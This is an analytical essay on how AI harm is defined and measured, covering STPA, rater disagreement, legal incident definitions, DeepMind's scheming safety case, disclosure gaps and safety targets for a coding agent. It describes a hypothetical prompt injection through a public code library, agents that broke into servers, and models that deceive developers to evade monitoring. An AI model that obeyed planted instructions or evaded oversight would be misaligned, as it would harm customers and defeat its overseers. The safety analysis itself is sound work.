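STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards, begins with choosing what counts as a loss. The method's handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as losing something that stakeholders value. Its examples include death, a damaged vehicle, a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information, unhappy customers and "any other loss that is unacceptable to the stakeholders".

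Analysts first identify the stakeholders, such as users, producers and operators. The stakeholders say what they value, and the analysts turn each value into a loss. If customers of the email company value privacy, for example, the loss is a leak of their messages. Stakeholders can also rank the losses. Analysts should record any losses they deliberately leave out.

Engineers then look for hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and write a constraint to prevent each one. Every constraint traces back to at least one loss, so the analysis covers only what someone named at the start. Leveson and Thomas allow management, regulators or customers to define the losses. In the email example, a leaked mailbox also contains messages from people who never chose the assistant, and the analysis covers their privacy only if someone includes it among the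 losses.

Deciding what counts as harm causes little trouble in aviation, where everyone agrees that a crash is a loss. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) argue that people disagree much more about harms from AI. They applied STPA to three AI systems and found that they needed to count performance and social losses as well as physical ones.

| System | Physical losses | Performance losses | Social losses |
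|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of sepsis in premature infants | Death or injury | Time, the doctor's reputation | Patient privacy |
| Automatic insulin doses | Death or injury | Efficiency, money | Comfort and autonomy |
| Image generator for storyboards | None | Efficiency, quality, reputation | Creativity, diversity, accessibility |

Only two of the fourteen losses are physical. A regulator who counted only deaths, injuries and damage to property or the environment would find nothing to measure in the image generator.

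Reducing one of these losses can increase another. The image generator has filters that block harmful prompts and pictures, but a stricter filter also blocks more legitimate work. Artists who fear losing creativity and a company that fears for its reputation would probably disagree about how strict the filter should be.

The lists also depend on whom the researchers consulted. For the sepsis system, the lead author met a developer and a data scientist and used a published paper. For the insulin system, she met two machine learning researchers every month for eight months. She consulted users only for the image generator, through eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, including artists and developers. Parents of premature infants or people with diabetes might have named other losses. Rismani and colleagues recommend involving affected communities and drawing on existing lists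 of harms and industry regulations.

### How disagreement limits measurement

After agreeing on a list, a developer still needs a judge, human or automated, to decide which outputs are harmful. When harmful outputs are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 1 output in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful output but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable ones. In a million outputs, it would flag 10 harmful ones and about 10,000 acceptable ones. The measured rate would be 1.001 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if no output were harmful.

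To detect that difference, the developer would have to know the judge's false-alarm rate to within about a thousandth of its value. They would also need about 400 million outputs for the difference to be even twice the typical variation due to chance. The developer therefore can't verify the true rate with the judge alone.

More judges can help if their errors are random. A second judge with the same error rate, working independently, would wrongly flag about 100 of the 10,000 acceptable outputs, and a third would wrongly flag about one of those 100. But suppose the first judge flags the 10,000 outputs because they contain mild swearing, which the developer considers acceptable. Other judges who object to swearing would flag all 10,000 too. The developer would then have two harm rates to measure, 1 in 100,000 by its own standard and about 1 in 100 by the judges'.

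Asking the same raters twice can separate random error from lasting disagreement. Suppose 20 per cent of raters flag an output the first time. If they did so at random, only about 20 per cent of those who flagged it will flag it again, but if they hold a settled view, nearly all of them will.

Majority voting reduces random error but hides lasting disagreement. If five raters each make a random error 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.9 per cent of the time. But if a fifth of the population always considers a certain output harmful and everyone else always considers it safe, a random panel of five will label it safe about 94 per cent of the time. A larger panel makes that label even more likely, although the same fifth still objects.

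People who rate AI safety disagree a lot. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a dataset of safety judgements with 123 ratings for each item. Agreement among raters was 0.24, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement about politeness, measured in another dataset, was 0.44. A low score could come from careless raters or from lasting disagreement. The raters' demographic groups predicted their safety ratings only weakly, which the paper attributes to the complexity of judging harm.

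Other studies have found clearer differences between groups. Real evaluations often use only three to five raters per item. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated such evaluations for AI-generated images by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men for each type of violation, and also flagged most of the images that men did. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that other groups marked safe. A developer who hired five raters could therefore get a different verdict on the same image depending on which group they came from.

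The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of raters. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports separate scores for how harmful raters found images to themselves and to others.

| Raters | Mean score for harm to self | Mean score for harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |

On either question, these groups differ by at most 0.24. Asking about others instead of oneself raises every group's score by at least 0.29.

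A demographically balanced panel of raters can still leave out important points of view. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's moral values and rating habits predict their safety labels better than their demographic groups do. Researchers often use demographics anyway, because asking every rater about their values is expensive. The paper's own analysis finds that culture matters even in safety datasets that weren't designed to reveal cultural differences.

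*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm, and recommends preserving disagreement where appropriate. A developer could do this by reporting a separate rate for each group, but someone would still have to decide which rate matters for the release decision.

### Legal definitions

Governments have written some of these choices into law. The table compares the current definitions in simplified form. California's law is known as SB 53 and New York's as the RAISE Act.

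| Source | Term | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI incident | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights |
| OECD | AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights |
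| California and New York | Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds |

The OECD definition has no minimum severity and includes harm that AI causes indirectly (full text in Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). Near misses count as hazards. In its explanation, *Name it to tame it*, the OECD accepts that harms such as a damaged reputation are hard to quantify and leaves each government to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

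The European definition overlaps with the OECD's but is narrower, mainly because it requires most harms to be serious. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting* points out that an AI system can cause a serious incident indirectly, for example if a doctor relies on its incorrect analysis and harms a patient. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act leaves many terms in the definition undefined or vague. The European Commission has published draft guidance to clarify them.

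In California and New York, harm counts only if a model contributes to it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The harm must also come from a single incident. If a medical model gave slightly wrong doses that killed 5,000 patients one at a time, the deaths would meet neither requirement.

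Both states also require developers to report *critical safety incidents*. New York's amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, lists four kinds.

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, which results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
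- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's list covers the same kinds of event, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if danger is imminent.

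On a literal reading of the law, a thief could copy a model's weights without causing a critical safety incident if nobody got hurt. A developer with a security goal against theft would still consider the theft an incident. In 2026, some agents broke into other companies' servers without hurting anyone. Such a break-in would count under the law only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. Under the OECD definition, it would be an incident if it harmed property or violated the rights that definition lists.

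The threshold of 50 people is recent. A mid-2025 analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 that required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the first version of New York's law also used 100 deaths. New York then adopted California's definition through an amendment that became law in March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026). An accident that killed 75 people would exceed the current threshold but neither of the earlier ones.

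### The DeepMind safety case

A developer who claims that a model can't cause severe harm has to say what "severe" means. Google DeepMind argued in a *safety case* that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

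Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining a DeepMind safety case. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that it does not define severe harm. In a separate paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society, not DeepMind, should decide whether a particular harm is severe.

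The reviewers replied that society has not agreed on what scale of harm counts as severe, so DeepMind has to state the scale it means. To continue, they adopted their own definition, which covers losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. An accident that killed 75 people would therefore count as catastrophic under California's definition but not as severe under the reviewers' definition.

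The definition of severe harm affects part of the reviewers' own argument. DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers give two counter-examples in which nobody needed stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, and perhaps neither would count under DeepMind's phrase about harming humanity.

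DeepMind reasonably argues that a company shouldn't decide alone how much harm society has to accept. But it could have stated the definition its tests use without claiming that everyone should adopt it. Readers with a lower threshold for harm would then know that the argument did not cover all the harms they cared about.

### Harms to investors and harms to everyone else

American securities law requires listed companies to consider harm from the investor's point of view. They must disclose risks that are *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. Harm to other people might still be disclosed, because it can lead to fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

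In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, then used language models to sort the incidents and disclosed risks into 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident.

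The gap depended heavily on the type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 per cent of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed a risk of the relevant type before the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. It had disclosed no matching risk before changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, and its next filing did not mention one.

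Companies could produce part of this gap by disclosing more about some types of risk than others. To check, the researchers randomly shuffled the types among each company's incidents in the same year. After shuffling, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of social system harms, compared with actual figures of 62 and 1 per cent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why companies disclosed almost none of the social harms in advance.

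Overall, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, it fell only from 99 per cent before 2024 to 96 per cent since then.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks companies face and leave out the harms other people bear. They favour either *double materiality*, which would require companies to disclose harms to others even when these cost the company nothing, or public authorities that make such harms expensive for companies. Their data fit this conclusion, but they could not observe what the incidents cost the companies, so some undisclosed incidents may have cost a company money that it failed to report.

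Whether a harm is material to investors also depends on the size of the company. A $10 million loss might ruin a small company but hardly matter to Alphabet, even if the victims suffer equally. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to interest these companies' investors.

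The study also depends on other people's choices about what counts as harm. The three databases define incidents differently and rely on media coverage, which overrepresents large companies in English-speaking countries. The sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. Matching by type gives companies credit for general warnings, so a stricter match would show less disclosure. A different list of incidents could raise or lower the result.

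### Whether catastrophes are an exception

People may disagree about whether rude replies, biased images or lost web traffic count as harm, but almost everyone would agree that half a million deaths do. Disagreement about harm might therefore matter little for the risks that worry many AI researchers most.

The legal definitions give this view some support. California and New York now share one definition, and the DeepMind reviewers' threshold is roughly similar. A disaster that killed 500,000 people would exceed every one of these thresholds, so nobody would have to settle whether the limit should be 50 or 100 deaths. A developer can also start working to prevent such a disaster before anyone agrees on how severe a rude reply is.

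But people who agree that an outcome is terrible can still disagree about how much weight a small chance of it deserves. If B's disaster meant 500,000 deaths, a buyer who minimised expected harm would count B as 500 deaths a year, while one who used CVaR at 0.95 would count 10,000. Someone who ignored any chance of 1 in 1,000 or less would count none. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (Van de Poel, 2025) points out that most traditional moral theories offer little help here. A Kantian may believe we must never use a person merely as a means, but it is unclear what this implies about a 1 per cent chance of doing so.

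It also matters who would die and who benefits. Suppose B's disaster would kill people in a town near the data centre that runs B. Nobody asked the residents, and they get none of the profits. The table applies four of the principles that van de Poel collects from the literature.

| The risk is acceptable if | Verdict on B |
|---|---|
| Its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms | Acceptable if the benefits are worth more than 500 deaths a year |
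| The people exposed have given informed consent | Unacceptable |
| It belongs to a fair system of risks that works to each exposed person's advantage | Unacceptable unless the residents start to benefit |
| Its effects can be reversed, repaired or compensated | Unacceptable, because nobody can compensate the dead |

Supporters of all four principles agree that 500,000 deaths would be a catastrophe. They disagree about whether anyone may run B.

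People also disagree about what to give up to avoid a catastrophe. Van de Poel's main example is the decision to impose lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments wanted to prevent deaths, but they also had to consider basic freedoms, the economy and young people's mental health. In the running example, replacing B with A removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster but guarantees 1,000 small harms. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how severe those harms are, so disagreement about small harms affects decisions about catastrophes too.

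### Risk perception

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour what risks they accept, by comparing the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. If A's harms fell only on users who had chosen the system and B's only on people who had not, weighting involuntary harms by 1,000 would raise B's expected harm from 500 to 500,000, while A's would stay at 1,000.

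Critics objected that past behaviour shows what people have put up with, which may differ from what they would choose if they knew the risks and had better options. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues instead asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power first, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth.

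The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths a year. The other groups also cared about dread, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. People told Slovic and his colleagues that nuclear power caused few deaths in an average year but would cause many in a disastrous one. They saw nuclear power much as a careful buyer would see B, so they didn't rank its risk high simply because they overestimated the average.

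Van de Poel considers some influences on these perceptions legitimate, such as whether a risk is voluntary and whether risks and benefits are fairly distributed. But he suggests that it might be irrational, or even immoral, to care more about a risk because it is unfamiliar, nearby or visible. After September 2001, some people drove because they feared flying, which led to extra road deaths. A regulator who followed every public fear could also increase the number of deaths. But considering only the number of deaths could mean ignoring whether the victims had any choice.

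### Moral uncertainty

The decision-maker may not know which moral theory is right. One proposed method, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, treats this like uncertainty about facts. The decision-maker assigns each theory a probability of being right, scores each option under each theory, and chooses the option with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities.

Van de Poel illustrates the method with invented scores for a lockdown. The decision-maker gives a 30 per cent probability to utilitarianism (the greatest benefit for the greatest number), 50 per cent to a theory that protects the most vulnerable, and 20 per cent to a libertarian theory.

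| Option | Utilitarian (30%) | Protect the vulnerable (50%) | Libertarian (20%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

A full lockdown wins. But the theories have no common unit, so the libertarian score of 60 could just as well be 120. If we double all the libertarian scores, the averages become 38, 27 and 31, and having no lockdown wins. A's small harms raised the same problem, except that there we were comparing mistakes instead of moral theories.

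When a theory can't provide meaningful scores, supporters of the method suggest using only its ranking of the options. The *Borda count* gives an option one point if a theory ranks it last, two if second and three if first. The averages are 1.7 for no lockdown, 2.3 for a partial one and 2.0 for a full one, so the partial lockdown wins. The same moral views have now supported all three options, depending on how we combine them.

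Van de Poel also objects that an average score does not properly justify a decision to the public. A government could tell shopkeepers that it closed their shops to protect vulnerable people, but it could hardly justify the closures by saying that a full lockdown scored 31 and the alternatives scored 26. He rejects several other methods too, including following the theory that the decision-maker finds most convincing.

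Instead, he recommends seeking *reflective equilibrium*. The decision-maker compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises both until they fit together. The decision-maker also considers moral uncertainty, which can be a reason to avoid an option that some plausible theory strongly condemns. The owner of B could discuss the risk with the town's residents, and they might find an arrangement that more of the principles allow, such as sharing the profits or moving the data centre. This method produces reasons that people can examine and dispute, but it has no formula to guarantee that two panels would reach the same answer.

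## Setting a safety target for an AI system

People who agree on what counts as harm still need a rule that someone can check. Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that reads a customer's software project, edits the files and runs commands. Customers start ten million sessions a year, and the company promises no more than one unauthorised action per ten million sessions. To check that promise, a tester would also need to know what counts as unauthorised, who decides, and how sure the company has to be that it has met the target.

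A complete target requires seven choices.

| Choice | Example for the coding agent | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The agent changes, deletes or sends anything outside the project without permission | The company calls awkward cases harmless |
| Judge | An outside auditor who can read the session records | The company marks its own work |
| Exposure | One session of up to an hour | The company picks the unit that gives the lowest rate |
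| Threat model | Ordinary customers, and strangers who can plant text in public code | The tests contain no attacks |
| Risk measure | Mean number of unauthorised actions | A good average conceals a possible mass failure |
| Level | One per ten million sessions | "Acceptable" means whatever the product achieves |
| Confidence | 95 per cent | A handful of clean tests is enough to pass |

Exposure is probably the easiest part to manipulate. If the agent takes 200 actions in a typical session, a limit of one unauthorised action per ten million actions would allow 200 a year instead of one. With a limit per session, the company could divide each hour of work into six sessions and report a rate six times lower, although its customers would be no better off. A yearly limit prevents this and becomes stricter as the product grows. That strictness is justified because, as *Where AI Assurance Might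 Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) warns, minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

Leaving out the threat model can do even more damage. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a public code library, the agent obeys it every time, and one session in 1,000 reads that library. The agent would then take 10,000 unauthorised actions a year, and tests on ordinary projects would have shown none of them.

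The choice of judge also affects the count. If the auditor's software catches only four in five unauthorised actions, a clean record is weaker evidence, and the company needs a quarter more sessions to support the same claim. An outside judge has less reason to overlook failures. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors can check whether a company has met its target, but they will struggle to do so if the target doesn't define the outcome.

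Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped to develop the safety case, write that it should give separate judgements of how safe the system is and how confident we can be in that assessment. If a company sees no unauthorised actions in 1,000 sessions, its observed failure rate is zero, but by the rule of three the 95 per cent upper bound is still about 1 in 333. That rate would allow 30,000 unauthorised actions a year.

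### Testing the coding agent

The company needs about 30 million clean sessions, or three years of use, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in ten million. One unauthorised action in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million sessions. For 50 per cent confidence, the company would need only seven million clean sessions, or about eight months of use.

An agent that only just meets the target would probably fail this test. With a true rate of one in ten million, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 million sessions without an unauthorised action. To have an 80 per cent chance, it would need a rate of about one in 134 million, 13 times better than the target.

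The agent also has to stay the same for three years. A company that releases a new version every month collects only about 830,000 sessions on each, enough to show at best that the rate is below about 1 in 280,000. A rate of 1 in 280,000 would allow 36 unauthorised actions a year. Records from older versions help only if the new version fails in the same ways.

Simulated sessions are faster. At 50 cents each, 30 million would cost $15 million, which a large developer could afford. But the simulated projects would have to resemble real ones, and the agent would have to behave as it does with real customers. The extrapolation methods in the section on rare harm need fewer sessions, but they rely on an assumption about failures that nobody has seen.

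### Adding a security clause

The limit on the average rate doesn't protect customers against the stranger with the code library. The company could therefore add a security clause:

No single outside input may cause the agent to publish a customer's passwords or delete a live database, even if the attacker has $50,000, a month to prepare and full knowledge of the agent's design.

The clause names only two outcomes because few companies could keep such a promise for every unauthorised action. It resembles a rule in civil aviation, which Bloomfield and Rushby mention, that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. However, two independent faults on the same flight are very rare, whereas someone who can plant one malicious document can usually plant two. The company should therefore treat everything that arrives by the same route as a single input, and require approval by another route,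 such as a code that the customer types, before any dangerous action.

The company could check the clause by hiring testers with the same budget as the attacker, but their failure would not prove that the next attacker will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby think that random testing and *red-teaming* (in which testers play the attacker) give very low confidence in a machine learning model, because nobody understands in detail how it works.

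They recommend surrounding the model with *guards*, simple components that check its behaviour as it runs, like the email company's block on unapproved addresses. A guard for the coding agent could block every command to a live database unless the customer has typed the code. Guards work when checking an action is easier than choosing one. A guard can easily detect the address of a database, but it would have trouble detecting a subtle security hole in the agent's code.

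In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such architectures in the company and government frameworks they examined. Two years later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection, including *sandboxes* (environments that isolate a model from other systems), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring.

### Capping the severity

The company can also restrict the agent's permissions so that even a successful attack does limited damage. The agent might work on a copy of the project, with no access to live systems and a low spending limit.

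Suppose that without these restrictions, 99 per cent of unauthorised actions cost $1,000 and 1 per cent cost $10 million. The restrictions cap the loss from any one action at $10,000.

| Loss per unauthorised action | No cap | Cap of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $100,990 | $1,090 |
| VaR at 0.95 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | $2,000,800 | $2,800 |
| Maximum loss | $10,000,000 | $10,000 |

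If L is the loss without a cap and M is the cap, the new loss is the smaller of L and M, so it is never greater than L. The mean, VaR, CVaR and maximum loss can't rise if no individual loss rises. People who disagree about which measure to use can therefore still agree on the cap. They don't have to agree on the probability of a disaster either, because the cap works whether that probability is 1 per cent or 10.

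The cap also makes testing easier. Suppose the company accepts $1 million of damage a year. With the cap, it can tolerate 100 unauthorised actions a year, or one per 100,000 sessions, even if every one of them does the maximum damage. To support that rate, it needs about 300,000 sessions with no unauthorised actions, which takes 11 days. Without the cap, it could tolerate only about ten unauthorised actions a year, and that figure depends on the guess that 1 per cent of them are disasters.

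But a cap on each action doesn't limit the total loss. If the malicious library reaches 10,000 sessions and each loses $10,000, the damage is $100 million. The company also needs a limit across sessions, such as a monitor that suspends every agent after 20 suspicious actions. That would hold the loss to about $200,000 if the monitor detected each action immediately.

Some losses are hard to cap in monetary terms. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secret information as an example of irreversible harm, so the agent should have no access to secrets it doesn't need. And the mathematical argument covers only losses the agent causes. Customers who find the restrictions annoying may run the agent's commands by hand without reading them, which moves the harm elsewhere, as in the earlier email attachment example.

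### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Developers of the most advanced models publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which describe how they intend to manage severe risks. Most of these frameworks set *capability thresholds* rather than limits on the probability of harm. Each threshold describes something a model can do, and the framework lists safeguards that the developer should have in place once a model reaches it.

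OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry, and defines two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a model with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. These thresholds are easier to test than a probability of disaster, because one demonstration can show that a model has a capability. But they cover only some of the seven parts of a target. A developer can establish that a model can attack well-protected computers without learning how often it will do so, for whom, or with what damage.

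The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier AI safety frameworks vary in their thresholds, in how often developers test, and in the buffers developers leave between test results and thresholds. Some developers commit to deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others commit only to pausing development.

Several companies revised their frameworks in 2026. Anthropic had originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that approach in February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic mainly justifies the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down. The April update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1*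 (2026), includes recommendations for the whole industry, regular risk reports with outside review, and a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's argument is a reason to doubt that a pause by one company would reduce total risk much, but it doesn't justify leaving the company's own level of risk unstated. A developer could publish the risk it believes it adds, explain why it is going ahead anyway, and let others judge the explanation.

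Google DeepMind (2025) added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" to its assessments. In April 2026, it introduced Tracked Capability Levels, a new kind of threshold, in some areas. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

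Astra also shows how a developer can act before it has proof. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion, the company could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September the company had run more tests, and *Path to Astra* then designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

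A rule that treats a model as dangerous unless tests rule it out puts the burden of proof on the developer. This is sensible when missing a dangerous model would cost much more than safeguarding a harmless one. Suppose the extra safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected damage if the model were Critical. The developer should apply them whenever the chance of Critical capability is above 1 per cent. But "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, so one evaluator might use the phrase at 1 per cent and another only at 20 per cent.

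In November 2026, OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry and suggested that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one, as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports. It named *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is the same whether the model works in a sandbox or runs a company's servers. A perplexity threshold could therefore determine when a developer has to present evidence of safety, but it couldn't serve as that evidence.

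### Risk acceptance in the European Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in its final version in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a full target. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that the code's safety and security chapter applies to models that pose systemic risks, which at the time meant those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

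Under Commitment 4, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers who sign the Code commit to specifying their criteria for accepting systemic risk, determining whether a model's risks are acceptable, and then deciding whether to continue developing, selling or using it. According to the paraphrase in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the thresholds should be clear and measurable, and developers should justify them and add safety margins for uncertainty and for safeguards that might fail.

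CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable but requires them to fix their criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust them just before a release. A developer that discovers its coding agent takes 50 unauthorised actions a year therefore can't respond by setting a limit of 60, though it could have chosen a limit of 1,000 at the start.

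A developer could also satisfy much of the Code with words instead of numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a template for companies that want to comply. Under its sample wording, a company would judge whether a risk is unacceptable using test results, threat modelling, the scale and probability of harm, and a safety margin. The sample threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model could do autonomously, much as the company frameworks do.

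The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to model providers and not to AI systems, although it includes a principle of assessing risks in context. A coding agent's severity cap depends on permissions that the agent's seller or customer may control. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that safety is a property of a whole system in its environment. American aviation authorities, for example, certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own. A model's developer could tell an agent's builder how often the model obeys malicious instructions, but the builder would then have to work out how much harm that could do.

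### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They based 65 criteria on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores.

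Anthropic came first with 34 per cent overall, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of their shortfall without new science.

Scores for defining *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk a company will accept, were especially low. Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others were below 10. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but did not set a tolerance for losing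 control of a model.

No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse either. Stelling and colleagues suggest one example, that jailbreaks should succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. They did find some numbers elsewhere, such as one of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI, which is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

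Developers can also drop their thresholds. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, a model xAI released that summer, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

The scores rate companies' written frameworks, so a company could score well by making promises it didn't keep, while a careful company with a short framework would score badly. A company can also get credit for defining a threshold that is far too lenient. The scoring involves judgement, and its standard comes from a framework that members of the same organisation, SaferAI, had proposed earlier. SaferAI also helped the company G42 write its framework, which came third. These problems cast little doubt on the finding about probability and severity, because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

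The assessment doesn't cover Anthropic's revision of February 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has graded more recent versions as part of a wider index. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven researchers and governance experts gave the latest grades, using public data and answers from the companies. The table compares the grades for safety frameworks in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

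| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped the red lines at which they had promised to stop development, according to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026). Yet the grades for Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks went up. A framework can improve in other ways, such as through outside review, while its limit on risk loosens, and a buyer who looked only at the grade would miss the looser limit.

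### How low the limit should be

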